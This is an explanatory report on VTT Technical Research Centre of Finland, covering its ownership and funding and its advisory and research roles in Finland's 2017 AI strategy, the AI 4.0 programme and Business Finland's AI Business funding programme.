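# VTT Technical Research Centre of Finland's role in Finland's national AI strategy and programmes

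## What is VTT, and how does Finland make and fund its AI policy?

VTT Technical Research Centre of Finland Ltd (VTT) is Finland's national applied research organisation, a limited company wholly owned by the Finnish state. Its research ranges from microchips and quantum computers to bioplastics and nuclear district heating. It also does research on artificial intelligence (AI) and has had a part in government policy on the subject. Finland was among the first countries to launch a national AI programme, in 2017. A second programme, on AI and other digital technologies in industry, followed in 2020. From 2018 to 2021, the state's innovation agency also ran a large funding programme for AI projects. VTT staff sat in the groups behind both national programmes, and VTT did research under the funding programme.

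### Owner and legal form

Until the end of 2014, VTT was a research centre within the state administration. It then became a company under two acts of Parliament, both listed in Finlex, the state's legal database. The first allowed the government to transfer the property and business of the old centre and the national measurement institute to a new company, with the state taking all the shares. The second, *Laki Teknologian tutkimuskeskus VTT Oy -nimisestä osakeyhtiöstä* (2014), has governed the company since 1 January 2015.

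Under that second act, VTT exists to promote the development and renewal of business, and to support the planning and execution of *yhteiskuntapolitiikka*, roughly "policy for society at large". Advising the government, for example by helping to write an AI strategy, is therefore part of what Parliament founded the company to do. The act also requires VTT to work as an independent and impartial research institute.

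The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment (the ministry) acts as VTT's owner on the state's behalf. According to the minutes of the 2026 annual general meeting, VTT's *Varsinainen yhtiökokous 1/2026* (2026), the meeting took place on the ministry's premises. The Minister of Economic Affairs, Sakari Puisto, represented the state, which was the only shareholder, with 2,525 shares and as many votes. The general meeting appoints VTT's board. The ministry also sets an earnings target for VTT's commercial research and can demand any information it needs to steer the company.

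VTT's wider goals come from a long-term performance agreement that it and its owner revise every year. VTT's *Cooperation with stakeholders* (2020) lists contributing to the cabinet's programme among the agreement's topics. The ministry can use such targets to steer VTT. According to the OECD, in 2017 the ministry made founding spin-off companies one of VTT's key performance indicators, an indicator that no other Finnish institute of its kind had at the time.

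VTT does not aim to make a profit. It uses any surplus to fund its own research, develop its skills and share its results, and its articles of association rule out dividends.

### Where the money comes from

VTT employed 2,349 people at the end of 2025, including 1,487 research staff, as it reported in its summary of the year. Its income was EUR 308.6 million, according to its *Annual and sustainability report 2025* (2026). VTT's annual accounts, *Tilinpäätös ja toimintakertomus 2025* (2026), give a more detailed breakdown. All the figures below are for the parent company, where VTT does its research.

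| Income in 2025 | EUR million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic research (turnover) | 126.1 | 41% |
| Commercial research (turnover) | 71.9 | 23% |
| General grant from the state | 99.7 | 32% |
| Other income | 10.9 | 4% |

In the act, "strategic" refers to the applied research and development, and the foresight work, that VTT does as a public task. Turnover under this heading includes projects that VTT has won in competition and that are partly funded by outside bodies, including Business Finland (the state agency that funds innovation and promotes exports) and the European Union. Commercial research is work that VTT sells to clients on business terms. VTT must keep separate accounts for the two, and may spend the ministry's grant only on non-commercial research.

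The grant covers about a third of VTT's income, and public bodies also supplied 64% of its turnover. Together these come to roughly EUR 227 million, or 73% of VTT's total income. Some of this public money comes from outside Finland, since 51% of turnover came from abroad and VTT is the country's largest recipient of EU research funding.

VTT's *Tax footprint, management and control in 2025* (2026) gives a larger figure for the grant than the table does. The ministry granted VTT EUR 131.3 million for 2025, of which VTT used EUR 127.3 million. That included EUR 27.6 million in compensation for value-added tax. The remaining EUR 99.7 million, the research part, is the figure in the table, and it has grown from EUR 87.1 million in 2023. VTT attributes the latest increase in the whole grant to higher tax compensation and to temporary funding. Its examples of temporary funding are a postdoctoral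 programme, small nuclear reactors and the scaling-up of a quantum computer, none of which is an AI programme.

The 2025 state budget included EUR 2,883.4 million for research and development, according to *Valtion tutkimus- ja kehittämisrahoituksen vuoden 2025 määrärahat kasvoivat vuoteen 2024 nähden* (2026) from Tilastokeskus, the national statistics office. VTT's EUR 99.7 million equals about 3.5% of that.

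VTT has reorganised since those accounts. In April 2026 it opened negotiations covering its entire staff of about 2,340 people, 1,730 of them in Espoo (VTT, 2026). In May it announced that it would cut 175 jobs and, from August, merge three business areas into two, "Digital systems" and "Materials and energy" (VTT, 2026). It also planned a new unit to strengthen the use of AI in research. Research on AI itself is mostly in the digital area, where VTT lists "physical AI" alongside quantum technology, microelectronics and several other fields. VTT's biggest commitments are outside AI. On 4 December 2026 it announced the largest project in its history, a chip and quantum technology hub (VTT, *New chip and quantum technology hub to sharpen Finland's global edge*, 2026).

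### What a research and technology organisation does

VTT is what Europeans call a research and technology organisation (RTO). RTOs do applied research for companies and government that falls between university science and finished products. TNO in the Netherlands and RISE in Sweden are also RTOs.

An RTO takes a result that already works in a laboratory and develops it until a company can use it, often with equipment that few companies would buy for themselves. Universities, by contrast, educate students and do much of a country's basic research, while funding agencies choose which projects to fund but don't do the research. In a presentation to companies, Krister Talvinen of VTT named technology transfer as the organisation's main method (Talvinen, 2026). In 2025, for example, VTT moved its microelectronics clean room to 200 mm silicon wafers, which prepares it for larger pilot work with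 companies. In Oulu, VTT runs a pilot facility where companies can develop and prototype medical devices. Sometimes no existing company is ready to take on a technology, so VTT helps to found one. More than 60 startups have come out of VTT, and together they employ nearly 900 people.

RTOs and universities overlap in some ways. VTT published 646 scientific articles in 2025, 770 of its staff hold a doctorate or a licentiate (a Finnish degree just below a doctorate), and the act allows the company to grant the title of professor. Universities also do projects with companies. However, an RTO does not have a university's teaching role, and it relies much more on paying clients and project partners.

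### Four levels of AI policy

The fullest short description of how Finland makes AI policy is in *Comparison of AI policies and programmes in Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden* (2023), a report by the research and technology organisations VTT, RISE and TNO, edited by Heikki Ailisto, a research professor at VTT. It divides the Finnish system into four levels. The description is useful, though the report acknowledges that it is simplified, and VTT helped write it and is part of the system it describes.

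The cabinet's programme, which coalition parties agree on when they form a government, is at the top of Finland's AI policymaking, but two of these programmes were poor guides to the AI policy that followed. Prime Minister Juha Sipilä's 2015 programme mentioned digitalisation 16 times and AI not at all, yet his cabinet launched the first national AI programme two years later. The programme of the next coalition, under Antti Rinne and then Sanna Marin, mentioned AI eight times. Six of those mentions concerned threats, ethics and the need for regulation, and none treated AI as a source of productivity or competitiveness. Marin's cabinet nonetheless started a programme to speed up the use of AI in companies. The same minister, Mika Lintilä, was responsible for AI in both periods, which may explain some of the continuity.

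The national AI programmes make up the second level. The ministry gathers a temporary group of experts and representatives from large companies, industry associations, universities, ministries and VTT, chaired by a well-known industry leader. The group splits into sub-groups, and a small secretariat supports them. The ministry gives the group a broad assignment, and the members set their own goals within it. They typically produce an interim report with an analysis and a vision, then a final report with recommendations for the public and private sectors. The recommendations have an effect only if others adopt them or if the publicity changes minds.

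Funding comes from two agencies at the third level. Business Finland, whose funding arm was called Tekes until 2018, pays for research, development and innovation with a commercial aim. The Academy of Finland, now the Research Council of Finland, pays for basic research. The two agencies began a ten-year computing programme, ICT2023, in 2014, before Finland had a national AI strategy. The programme's 2017 and 2021 calls for proposals named machine learning and AI. Of the about EUR 60 million awarded in yearly rounds, only around a tenth clearly went to AI or machine learning.

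Companies, public authorities, universities and RTOs make up the fourth level, which carries out the work. One of the larger undertakings at this level is the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), which Aalto University, the University of Helsinki and VTT run together. The Academy gave it EUR 20 million. The partners estimate its overall budget for 2019–2026 at EUR 360 million, which includes their own funds and all the AI projects they bring in from Business Finland, the EU, companies and other sources.

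VTT thus has a role on two levels. It is an adviser on the second, where its people belong to the groups that write recommendations, and a research provider on the fourth, where it applies for project funding and carries out the projects. The ministry works mainly on the second level, but as VTT's owner it also has direct influence over one organisation on the fourth.

### Three programmes, one of them with money

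Three programmes matter most for VTT's role, and they overlapped in time.

| Years | Programme | Who set it up | Money to carry out its aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | Age of AI (*Tekoälyaika*) | The ministry, under the Sipilä cabinet | None |
| 2018–2021 | AI Business | Business Finland | Yes, with a total volume of EUR 235 million |
| 2020–2022 | AI 4.0 (*Tekoäly 4.0*) | The ministry, under the Marin cabinet | None |

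The Age of AI programme, whose 2017 report was Finland's first AI strategy, had only enough money to hold events and write reports. It could not instruct public authorities or funding agencies, and it had no power over regulation. AI 4.0, for which Lintilä appointed a steering group in November 2020, had no budget of its own. The AI Business programme, by contrast, awarded grants to companies and research organisations. Its EUR 235 million volume combined these public grants with participants' own money.

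The programmes in which VTT gave advice therefore could not pay anyone to follow it. Another ministry-led AI programme did have money. AuroraAI, which the Ministry of Finance ran from 2020 to 2022, aimed to bring citizens personalised public services. It had no exact budget but could draw on about EUR 11 million. AuroraAI was meant to build something, whereas the ministry leading the programmes VTT advised had asked its two groups for a direction and left agencies and companies to find the means to follow it.

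The second level has changed since AI 4.0 ended. The Finnish Government's list of AI projects (Valtioneuvosto, 2025) includes a coordination project that was to run from October 2024 to October 2026. The ministries' joint digital office was to describe the state of AI in Finland, define the country's strengths and share good practice. The transport and communications ministry and the education and culture ministry were responsible for AI coordination, while the economic affairs ministry was responsible for a growth programme for the data economy. According to a second document (Valtioneuvosto, 2025), the office was also to study how leading countries organise AI policy and propose a model for Finland, perhaps with a national AI coordinator. The third level is changing too. In May, Business Finland (2026) announced that it would reform its programmes around selected growth areas.

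### Adviser, dependant and competitor

VTT advises the state, depends partly on the state for money, and competes for the research funding that its advice concerns. The ministry that convened both national AI programmes also owns VTT, agrees its targets and pays its grant. When a programme recommends more applied research, VTT is among the most likely applicants. VTT's 2025 accounts list possible cuts in national and European public funding among its most significant risks.

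The same overlap appears outside the AI programmes. In a statement to Parliament on the EU's next research budget, VTT (2026) called the European Commission's proposal to nearly double the Horizon Europe research programme very important. It cited growth and Finland's success in open competition. That argument may well be right, but VTT would also be one of the main beneficiaries, since it receives about 15% of the Horizon Europe money that comes to Finland.

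The advice may still be good. VTT is legally required to be independent, and people who run applied AI projects know things about them that civil servants do not. It would also be hard to find advisers in Finland who have that knowledge but no stake in the outcome. According to Talousvaliokunta's *Valtioneuvoston selvitys*, Parliament's Commerce Committee heard experts from the ministry, Business Finland, the state's scientific computing centre CSC, VTT, FCAI and the technology industry's association when it took up the EU's action plan for AI in 2025. Most of them represented bodies that hand out research money, receive it, or have members who do.

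## What did VTT contribute to the 2017 strategy?

In 2017 VTT published its own proposals for Finnish AI policy, and two of its managers sat on the bodies that wrote the national strategy. The proposals and the strategy have a lot in common. The strategy cites VTT's paper and seems to borrow its definition of AI, but VTT was only one of many possible sources for most of the strategy's recommendations.

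### VTT's own proposals

VTT set out the proposals in a short Finnish-language policy brief, *Tuottoa ja tehokkuutta Suomeen tekoälyllä* (2017), roughly "Returns and efficiency for Finland through AI". Heikki Ailisto wrote it with Heli Helaakoski, Mikko Dufva and Tuomo Tuikka. More than 70 VTT experts contributed through interviews and workshops, and some company representatives gave their views.

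The authors expected the largest effects in the next few years to come from automating routine information work, such as customer advice, loan decisions and benefit claims. They wrote that AI could already do 25–40% of work, depending on the sector, though the brief doesn't name the studies behind this figure. In VTT's *Finland will be a winner in the Artificial Intelligence disruption*, a blog post about the brief, Ailisto gave the same range, but as a forecast for about ten years ahead.

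VTT made six recommendations:

- Hold a public discussion about how AI and automation will affect daily life, work and society.
- Use AI in the fields where Finland is already strong.
- Set ambitious targets for company-led innovation projects, and make them answer for the results.
- Keep the ownership and value creation of internationally successful companies in Finland.
- Restrict trials and adoption no more than citizens' safety and rights require.
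- "Learn to learn", so that people can keep renewing their skills throughout life.

VTT argued that Finland should concentrate on its strong fields because it was too small to compete everywhere. It estimated that Finland had less than half a percent of the world's resources for developing AI, and thought that the country spread its research too thinly. Finland could instead add AI to things it already did well. Despite arguing for focus, VTT named many candidate fields and did not rank them. They included the process industry, mobile machinery, ships, telecommunications, health care, forestry, defence, software and public services.

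VTT argued for domestic ownership because of how software makes money. A factory robot has to be built for each new customer, but a company that has automated loan decisions in software can sell the same program to another bank at almost no extra cost. Its income can therefore grow much faster than its expenses, and one or a few suppliers may dominate each field. VTT pointed out that this would affect where profits arise and what governments can tax. It wanted the government to steer state investment companies towards growing AI firms and to encourage pension companies to invest in them too. Ailisto added in the blog post that such "gems" had gone to foreign buyers too often.

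VTT also wanted public funding for projects led by a company or group of companies to depend on success, and a project that worked might earn a large pilot order. Otherwise VTT gave the state a fairly modest role. It expected much of the change to happen without active government, as long as the government allowed it. But it did suggest preparing for a possible decline in paid work, for example by sharing work or introducing a basic income.

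### Farming and strong AI

VTT compared AI with the mechanisation of farming since the 1950s to show how deep the change might go. According to Ailisto's blog post, about half of Finland's people worked in farming and forestry after the Second World War, but five decades later the share was 2.5%, production had risen, and output per working hour had grown twentyfold. Most of those who left the farms found better-paid jobs in industry and services, though some had to go to Sweden for them. The brief also acknowledged that the shift had at times caused heavy unemployment.

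VTT was less consistent about speed. In the brief, it wrote that the AI transition would resemble the farming one in both duration and effects. But according to ETN's *Ei ole varaa jäädä tekoälyttömäksi*, a trade-press report from the day VTT presented the brief, Ailisto and VTT's scientific director, Anne Ritschkoff, expected AI to do the same to industry significantly faster. The farming example is reassuring largely because the change was slow. Over fifty years, many farmers can retire while their children train for other work, but over ten years the same people have to change jobs.

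Later, in VTT's *The only way that AI can provide a new source of wealth*, Ailisto put more weight on the risk, arguing that greater efficiency reduces jobs and hurts the economy unless new and different jobs appear at the same time.

The brief also covered "strong AI", meaning AI with broad understanding and human-like consciousness, which VTT considered still far off. In VTT's view, every success so far was narrow AI, which worked well for a single game or type of diagnosis but had no understanding of anything else. It thought the impression that rapid progress was leading to strong AI was largely an illusion. General-purpose models have since been used for work as varied as writing software and proving famous mathematical conjectures, so VTT's description of AI as narrow no longer fits, although whether AI can be conscious remains disputed.

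### When the brief came out

VTT published the brief between March and October 2017, before the strategy came out, so it could have been an influence. The brief gives a year but no month, but it mentions Intel's purchase of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of vision systems for cars, which Intel announced in March 2017. The strategy, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Finland's Age of Artificial Intelligence*, cites the brief and came out in Finnish on 23 October.

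The minister, Mika Lintilä, appointed the head of the programme's steering group on 18 May, in the middle of that period. VTT's brief does not mention the programme and criticises Finland for not yet investing in AI at the national level. This is weak evidence that the brief predates the appointment. The strategy's writers certainly had the brief before they finished, but they may not have had it when they started.

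### VTT's seats in the programme

The steering group had ten members: six from business, two from government and two from research. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä of the packaging company Huhtamäki, was one of the business members. The research members were Samuel Kaski, a professor at Aalto University, and Antti Vasara, VTT's managing director.

VTT also had a seat on the six-person secretariat, held by Kalle Kantola, a research director. The other five members worked for ministries or for Tekes, now part of Business Finland. Kantola had also helped guide VTT's brief and commented on it. The secretariat seat may have been the more useful of VTT's two, because the steering group met only five times before the strategy came out, and its chair and deputy chair singled out the secretariat in their preface as "particularly intensely involved".

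Three sub-groups supported the steering group. Kantola belonged to the one on expertise and innovations, and Vasara to the one on data and the platform economy. *Leading the way into the age of artificial intelligence* (2019), the ministry's final report on the programme, lists Tuikka, one of the brief's four authors, as a later member of the data sub-group. It lists nobody from VTT in the third sub-group, on work and society, or in an ethics group that the programme added in 2018. Ailisto, the brief's lead author, belonged to none of these bodies.

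VTT's people were thus in the groups on technology and business. None were in the groups on jobs and ethics, even though VTT's brief had covered both subjects and one of its authors, Dufva, studied the transformation of work.

### Six recommendations and eight actions

The strategy has eight "key actions", each with several proposals under it. The table sets them against VTT's brief.

| Key action in the strategy | Main proposals | Closest point in VTT's brief |
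|---|---|---|
| 1. Make companies more competitive through AI | Company-led networks in fields such as energy, health care, transport and industry; innovation vouchers | Close match: strong fields and company-led projects |
| 2. Use data in all sectors | Clearer law on access to data; more control for citizens over their own data | No recommendation |
| 3. Make AI faster and easier to adopt | An AI accelerator; test areas with simple licensing | Partial match: few limits on trials, Finland as a test site |
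| 4. Ensure top-level expertise | A centre of excellence; a master's degree; training for all ages; recruitment abroad | Partial match: lifelong learning, research concentrated in selected universities |
| 5. Make bold decisions and investments | Investment in selected areas; permanent increases of EUR 100 million in innovation funding from 2019 and from 2020 | Partial match: concentration, but no sum of money |
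| 6. Build the world's best public services | Aurora, a network of digital assistants for citizens | No recommendation, though VTT lists public services as a promising field |
| 7. Establish new cooperation models | Public-private partnerships; a team of AI experts under the prime minister | No recommendation |
| 8. Make Finland a trendsetter | Influence on the EU's AI agenda; marketing of Finnish strengths | No recommendation |

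The steering group's reasoning is closest to VTT's in action 5. Both called Finland's resources marginal by international standards and concluded that the country should invest in a few selected areas. Both also criticised scattered effort, and the steering group wrote that Finland had divided its resources among separate small projects.

Two of VTT's recommendations are not among the eight actions. One is the public discussion, which the steering group addressed elsewhere in the strategy. The group promised a debate on ethics, opened online workshops to citizens, and left work and unemployment security for further study.

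The other is domestic ownership. The strategy's steering group observed that large companies had been buying promising young AI firms, but it proposed nothing to keep Finnish ones Finnish-owned, and it listed low foreign investment among the country's weaknesses. The two positions are compatible, since a foreign company can open a laboratory in Finland without buying a Finnish firm. But VTT was worried about losing companies, while the steering group was worried about failing to attract them. Foreign purchases of Finnish AI companies later gave VTT more reason to worry.

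The strategy goes well beyond the brief on data, public services and the EU, and it also goes further on funding. VTT had not named a sum, and its clearest request for new research posts was for university professorships. The steering group wanted large permanent increases in innovation funding, with equal support for basic research, applied research and innovation. It noted a worrying fall in applied research in particular, which is VTT's main business.

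VTT also appears by name under action 3. The accelerator was to bring together 10–15 companies, which would supply data and money, and researchers who could help them try out AI. The steering group suggested research institutes as possible hosts and listed VTT among the organisations that would carry out the plan. So the proposals VTT stood to gain most from are in the strategy it helped to write, not in its own brief. VTT's interest in them doesn't make them bad proposals, and other members had reasons to want them too.

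### Why a match does not prove influence

The ministry counted 64 experts who took part in work on the strategy, and another 72 attended an open workshop. Any of them could have suggested company networks, test sites or better education.

The main goal also predated the brief. Aalto University reported on the country's ambitions and Prime Minister Juha Sipilä's AI panel in February 2017, before the earliest possible date for VTT's paper. The item survives as FCAI's *Finland wants to be world's number one in artificial intelligence* (2017). Lintilä then wrote the aim of being the world's best at applying AI into the steering group's assignment, so the group did not need VTT's advice to concentrate on application.

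VTT and the steering group also both relied on a study by the consultancy Accenture that placed Finland among the countries likely to gain most from AI. The steering group cited *Digibarometri 2017* (2017) as well, an annual review of digitalisation from Etla, a Finnish economic research institute. The review took AI as its theme and surveyed the state of Finnish companies and research that spring.

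The strategy's wording is better evidence of VTT's influence than the ideas the two texts share. In its brief, VTT defined AI as what lets "machines, devices, programs, systems and services" act sensibly according to the task and the situation, a definition it had adapted from the computer scientists Nils Nilsson, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The strategy's definition lists the same five items in the same order, followed by the same phrase about task and situation, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Kantola worked on both texts and could easily have carried the sentence from one to the other. The steering group also cited the brief in a passage on automating routine information work.

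These borrowings show that VTT helped to describe the problem, but they are much weaker evidence that it influenced the eight actions. If VTT had shaped the actions strongly, one would expect them to include its most distinctive recommendation, domestic ownership, but the steering group left it out. Other people were also proposing most of the VTT recommendations that did appear.

### From centre of excellence to FCAI

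Under action 4, the steering group asked for an international centre of excellence in AI and "applied basic research", meaning basic research with experiments that companies can use directly. Because Finland had few AI researchers, the centre would bring them together physically and online. VTT's brief had proposed something similar, but it would have concentrated AI research in selected universities and did not mention a role for VTT.

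Aalto University and the University of Helsinki launched such a centre, FCAI, and VTT joined them in June 2018 as the third founding member. FCAI expected VTT to bring its industry contacts and experience of applied technology, so that research from the two universities would reach companies and public bodies faster. VTT similarly describes its task as working on how people use the results in practice. Ailisto, who took charge of VTT's FCAI operations and joined the centre's steering group, planned to do this through joint research projects with industry.

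The strategy may not have caused all of this. The Academy of Finland had already opened its "flagship" call for large research centres when the strategy came out, and the steering group mentioned that call in its own text. The final report says that its lists of achievements include work others were already doing independently of the programme.

The Academy's grant is only about 6% of FCAI's estimated EUR 360 million budget for 2019–2026. The total therefore mostly reflects how much AI research the three partners do, not how much new money the strategy brought in. The more than 400 researchers whom VTT counts as part of FCAI work for the three partners, so that figure also mostly reflects the size of the partners' own research.

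That funding period ends this month. Most of the research could in principle continue, because about 94% of the estimated budget came from sources other than the Academy's grant. But a joint centre also needs someone to pay for shared programmes and coordination, so the budget figures do not show whether Aalto, the University of Helsinki and VTT will keep FCAI together from 2027 or continue separately.

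### VTT in the 2019 final report

By the time the ministry published the final report in June 2019, the programme had gained three more key actions, on changes in work, trustworthy AI and security. The first two brought the programme closer to the public discussion that VTT had recommended.

The programme had also brought together 15 company-led networks, with people from more than 100 organisations. These resembled VTT's idea of company-led projects, but the programme had no money for conditional funding or pilot orders, so it offered expert advice, contacts and help with funding applications instead. It also found that rewarding success with an order, as VTT had suggested, could be difficult. Under Finnish procurement law, a public health care provider that has helped to develop a product may still have to put the purchase out to tender, so it could not simply promise the order to its partner.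 The steering group recommended a review of the law.

The final report lists VTT as one of the three organisations that prepared FCAI in 2018. VTT is also among the more than 60 organisations that had accepted the programme's AI ethics challenge by March 2019, alongside companies such as Microsoft Finland and public bodies such as the tax administration. The membership lists include Vasara, Kantola and Tuikka. The steering group and the secretariat, whose members still included Vasara and Kantola, wrote the report, so it is not an outside assessment of VTT's work.

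## What did VTT do in the AI 4.0 and AI Business programmes?

VTT had a smaller formal role in AI 4.0 than in the Age of AI programme. It had no seat on the steering group, but one of its staff was in the secretariat and three others were in the sub-groups. In the AI Business programme, VTT's main task was to bring companies from the same industry together in joint projects. Neither Business Finland's announcement of the results nor the case studies in a later evaluation name a VTT project, but the evaluation's figures give an upper limit on the grant money VTT can have received.

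### AI 4.0 and the twin transition

Jussi Herlin of the lift manufacturer Kone chaired the AI 4.0 steering group. According to the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment of Finland's *Artificial Intelligence 4.0 First interim report* (2021), the group was to describe how far advanced digitalisation had come, propose what Finland should aim for, suggest actions for the current government term, and work out how to put them into practice. The group thought Finnish companies invested too little in digital technology, and that small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) were slow to find new ways of creating value. It therefore concentrated on manufacturing, and on SMEs in particular.

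The group's theme was the "twin transition", meaning simultaneous digital and green change. The vision was that Finnish industry would be clean, efficient and digital by 2030. A factory may use AI to save energy, but computing also consumes energy. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment of Finland's *Artificial Intelligence 4.0 programme* (2022), the final report in English, acknowledges that digital technologies have a "massive carbon footprint".

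Four sub-groups each worked on one goal, as the second interim report, Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö's *Suomesta voittaja kaksoisiirtymässä* (2021), sets out. (The name is Finnish for the same ministry.)

| Goal | Sub-group | Chair |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen Finland's lead in AI by investing in key technologies | Technology leadership | Teemu Roos, University of Helsinki |
| Use digital technology for economic, social and environmental gains by 2035 | Digital green transition | Cristina Andersson, Airawise |
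| Have more digitally advanced industrial SMEs, by global comparison | SMEs' digital capabilities and innovation cooperation | Joonas Mikkilä, Federation of Finnish Enterprises |
| Gain more influence over the EU's AI, data and industrial strategies | Effective EU cooperation | Samuli Savo, Stora Enso |

A fifth sub-group handled communications, and planned to collect 50–60 stories of SMEs that had benefited from new technology.

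The final report, published in Finnish in October 2022, kept the four goals and set three priorities under them: research and investment in key technologies, digital skills in industrial SMEs, and international leadership in the twin transition. Its eleven measures included a national research agenda, "digital agents" to advise SMEs, a growth programme for the data economy, and a high-level EU "AI envoy", preferably a Finn.

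The programme's indicators ranged from more frequent mentions of Finland in EU reports to average growth of 30% a year in public and private spending on research, development and innovation in key technologies. That growth would multiply the spending about eightfold from 2022 to 2030, and the programme had no budget of its own to contribute.

The steering group, whose term ended in spring 2023, proposed that the ministry set up a permanent roundtable to follow up the plan afterwards. The roundtable would have its own secretariat and include companies, unions, researchers, funders and ministries. The group warned that without better coordination, the measures from this and other programmes might remain unconnected.

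### VTT's people in AI 4.0

The steering group had 12 members, including the chair and vice chair. The two from research organisations were Roos and Minna Lanz of Tampere University. In the first programme, VTT's managing director had been one of the two research members.

VTT kept its place in the secretariat, where Riikka Virkkunen served throughout the programme. The first interim report lists only three secretariat members, one each from the ministry, Business Finland and VTT. The steering group settled its vision and goals during that period, so Virkkunen was well placed to influence them, although the membership lists don't show whether she did. The secretariat later grew to four members.

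The ministry's final report lists three more VTT people among the 40 sub-group experts: Heikki Ailisto, lead author of VTT's 2017 brief; Tua Huomo, an executive vice president; and Harri Nieminen, a co-creation manager. The lists do not show which sub-groups the three belonged to, or therefore which goals they worked on. Ailisto's research on AI in industry would suit either the technology group or the one on SMEs. None of the five chairs came from VTT.

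VTT's publication database lists two of the programme's reports, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Finland to become a winner in a dual transition* and the Artificial Intelligence 4.0 programme's *Finland as a leader in the twin transition*. VTT presumably counts them as partly the work of its staff. Both reports list the sub-groups and Demos Helsinki, a think tank, as joint authors, and Demos Helsinki compiled the second interim report from the sub-groups' drafts. It is therefore hard to tell from the authorship alone which passages VTT wrote.

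VTT also had a small part in the closing seminar on 10 February 2023. The schedule, Tekoäly 4.0 -ohjelma's *Suomi kaksoissiirtymän suunnannäyttäjänä* (2023), lists Laura Juvonen of VTT and Savo for a ten-minute summary of a panel on key technologies, competitiveness and international cooperation. The comparison with RISE and TNO that VTT published the same day criticised how Finland had run both national AI programmes.

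### VTT's work in the final report

VTT's influence is easier to see in the final report's content. The report cites VTT's 2022 paper on promising technologies four times, on subjects such as quantum technology and cybersecurity. One citation supports the statement that long-term funding helps companies and researchers cooperate. That statement is part of a measure that calls for more research funding, adapted to the needs of research institutes. VTT is a research institute, so its paper is not independent support for that recommendation, even if the point about long-term funding is correct.

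The steering group wanted the ministry to write a national quantum strategy, followed by programmes that would draw partly on VTT's quantum work. VTT also hosts an online coaching tool that the programme created for organisations that want more influence in the EU.

The most distinctive borrowing may be the "carbon handprint". A company's carbon footprint is the emissions it causes, while its handprint is the good it does by offering others low-carbon products and services. The word appears in the titles of two of the eleven measures. One would direct more public money to digital products that increase the handprint, and the other would help companies increase theirs worldwide. The final report refers to VTT's work with LUT University on extending the idea to other environmental effects, and gives a handprint project that VTT coordinated as an example. But it also mentions a handprint award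 from CLC, a Finnish business network on climate, so VTT was not alone in promoting the idea, and someone outside VTT could have proposed it.

### AI Business and VTT's role in it

The AI Business programme began as a funding campaign called Augmented Intelligence. Business Finland's predecessor, Tekes, launched it in February 2017 to help SMEs and startups use AI and data. Finland then had fewer than 20 AI startups, according to Business Finland's *AI Business program boosted the development, growth, and internationalization* (2022).

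Demand was high, and the agency also wanted larger companies to take part through "co-innovation" projects with several partners. In January 2018 it therefore turned the campaign into a four-year programme. The programme aimed to increase Finland's international business in digital services and create more high-value jobs in the country by 2025. Like the national strategy, it concentrated on applying AI.

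*Shaping Finland's Digital Future* (Johannesson, Knudsen et al., 2025), an evaluation by the consultancy Amsterdam Data Collective for Business Finland, states that the strategy guided the programme. But the campaign started three months before Lintilä appointed the head of the strategy's steering group, so the strategy did not start the funding, though it may have helped it grow.

According to VTT, RISE and TNO, VTT had a "key" role, which was to build consortia around particular industries, while universities were to bring new AI research into companies. They based this on interviews with six people outside VTT, including Outi Keski-Äijö, who ran the programme for Business Finland. But when Johannesson and colleagues asked the programme's head about its partners, they recorded FCAI, of which VTT is a member, and universities such as Aalto and Helsinki.

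It would help to look at VTT's own projects, but the evaluation's two case studies from the programme do not name VTT as a partner:

- **APASSI** (2019–2021) had a budget of EUR 3.2 million. Outotec, a supplier of technology to the mining and metals industries, worked with a network of around 25 SMEs to develop autonomous industrial processes. The evaluators reported an "innovative product" and new joint projects, without saying what the product was.
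- **AIGA** studied how organisations can make automated decisions transparent and reliable. The partners were the Finnish Tax Administration, six companies, and the universities of Turku and Helsinki.

APASSI at least shows what an industry consortium could look like, with one large company and many smaller ones working on a shared problem.

According to the evaluation, all public research organisations together received EUR 20.1 million from the programme and added EUR 11.1 million of their own. VTT's grants were less than EUR 20.1 million, since universities shared that sum, and they were spread over several years. VTT's income in 2025 alone was over EUR 300 million. Companies may also have used some of their own funding to buy research from VTT, which would not appear in the EUR 20.1 million. Even so, AI Business was probably a minor source of income for VTT.

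The programme's head told the evaluators that co-innovation projects worked for larger companies, but that Business Finland had no suitable funding instrument for startups or universities.

### How large was the programme?

Business Finland and the evaluators give different figures for the programme's size.

| | Business Finland | Johannesson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 347 | 309 |
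| Total volume | EUR 235 million | EUR 238.3 million |
| Business Finland's share | Not stated | EUR 132.8 million (56%) |
| Average volume per project | EUR 677,000 | EUR 771,000 |
| Average Business Finland funding per project | Not stated | EUR 430,000 |

The totals are within 2% of each other. Participants supplied almost half the money, with EUR 94.4 million coming from companies and EUR 11.1 million from public research organisations. But Business Finland's announcement gives the impression that the agency itself paid out EUR 235 million.

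Business Finland's share included EUR 55.6 million in grants and EUR 56.2 million in loans to companies. Without the loans, public support comes to roughly EUR 76 million, or about a third of the total volume. Business Finland had originally expected to provide EUR 165 million.

The gap of 38 projects is harder to explain. The evaluators wrote that their figures include the 2017 campaign, but their yearly amounts for 2018–2023 alone add up to the full EUR 132.8 million, apart from rounding. They may therefore have missed some small projects from 2017, or the two sources may have counted joint projects differently. The averages also cover projects of very different sizes. Business Finland funded almost 100 proof-of-concept projects, in which a company tested AI on a customer's problem, and these were presumably much smaller than a consortium like APASSI.

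### Did the programme increase exports?

Business Finland announced that the combined exports of SMEs in the programme had grown more than 2.5-fold in four years, to about EUR 280 million. VTT, RISE and TNO repeated the claim and concluded that the programme achieved its main goal. The evaluation gives the underlying figures, which the programme's final report took from the tax authority.

| SMEs in funded projects | 2016 | 2020 | Growth |
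|---|---|---|---|
| Exports, EUR million | 176 | 457 | 2.6-fold |
| Turnover, EUR million | 488 | 1,050 | 2.2-fold |
| Employees | 3,087 | 6,457 | 2.1-fold |

Exports therefore grew by EUR 281 million. Business Finland seems to have mistaken this increase for the total when it reported that exports grew to EUR 280 million, and VTT and its partners copied the error. The correct total is higher, so the error made the programme look less successful than it appears to have been.

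The data do not show whether the programme caused the growth. They cover companies that were SMEs in 2016 or were founded later, so a company founded in 2018 would add exports only to the second column. Johannesson and colleagues pointed out that the final report omits the number of companies included in each year's figures, so some of the growth may only reflect a larger number of companies.

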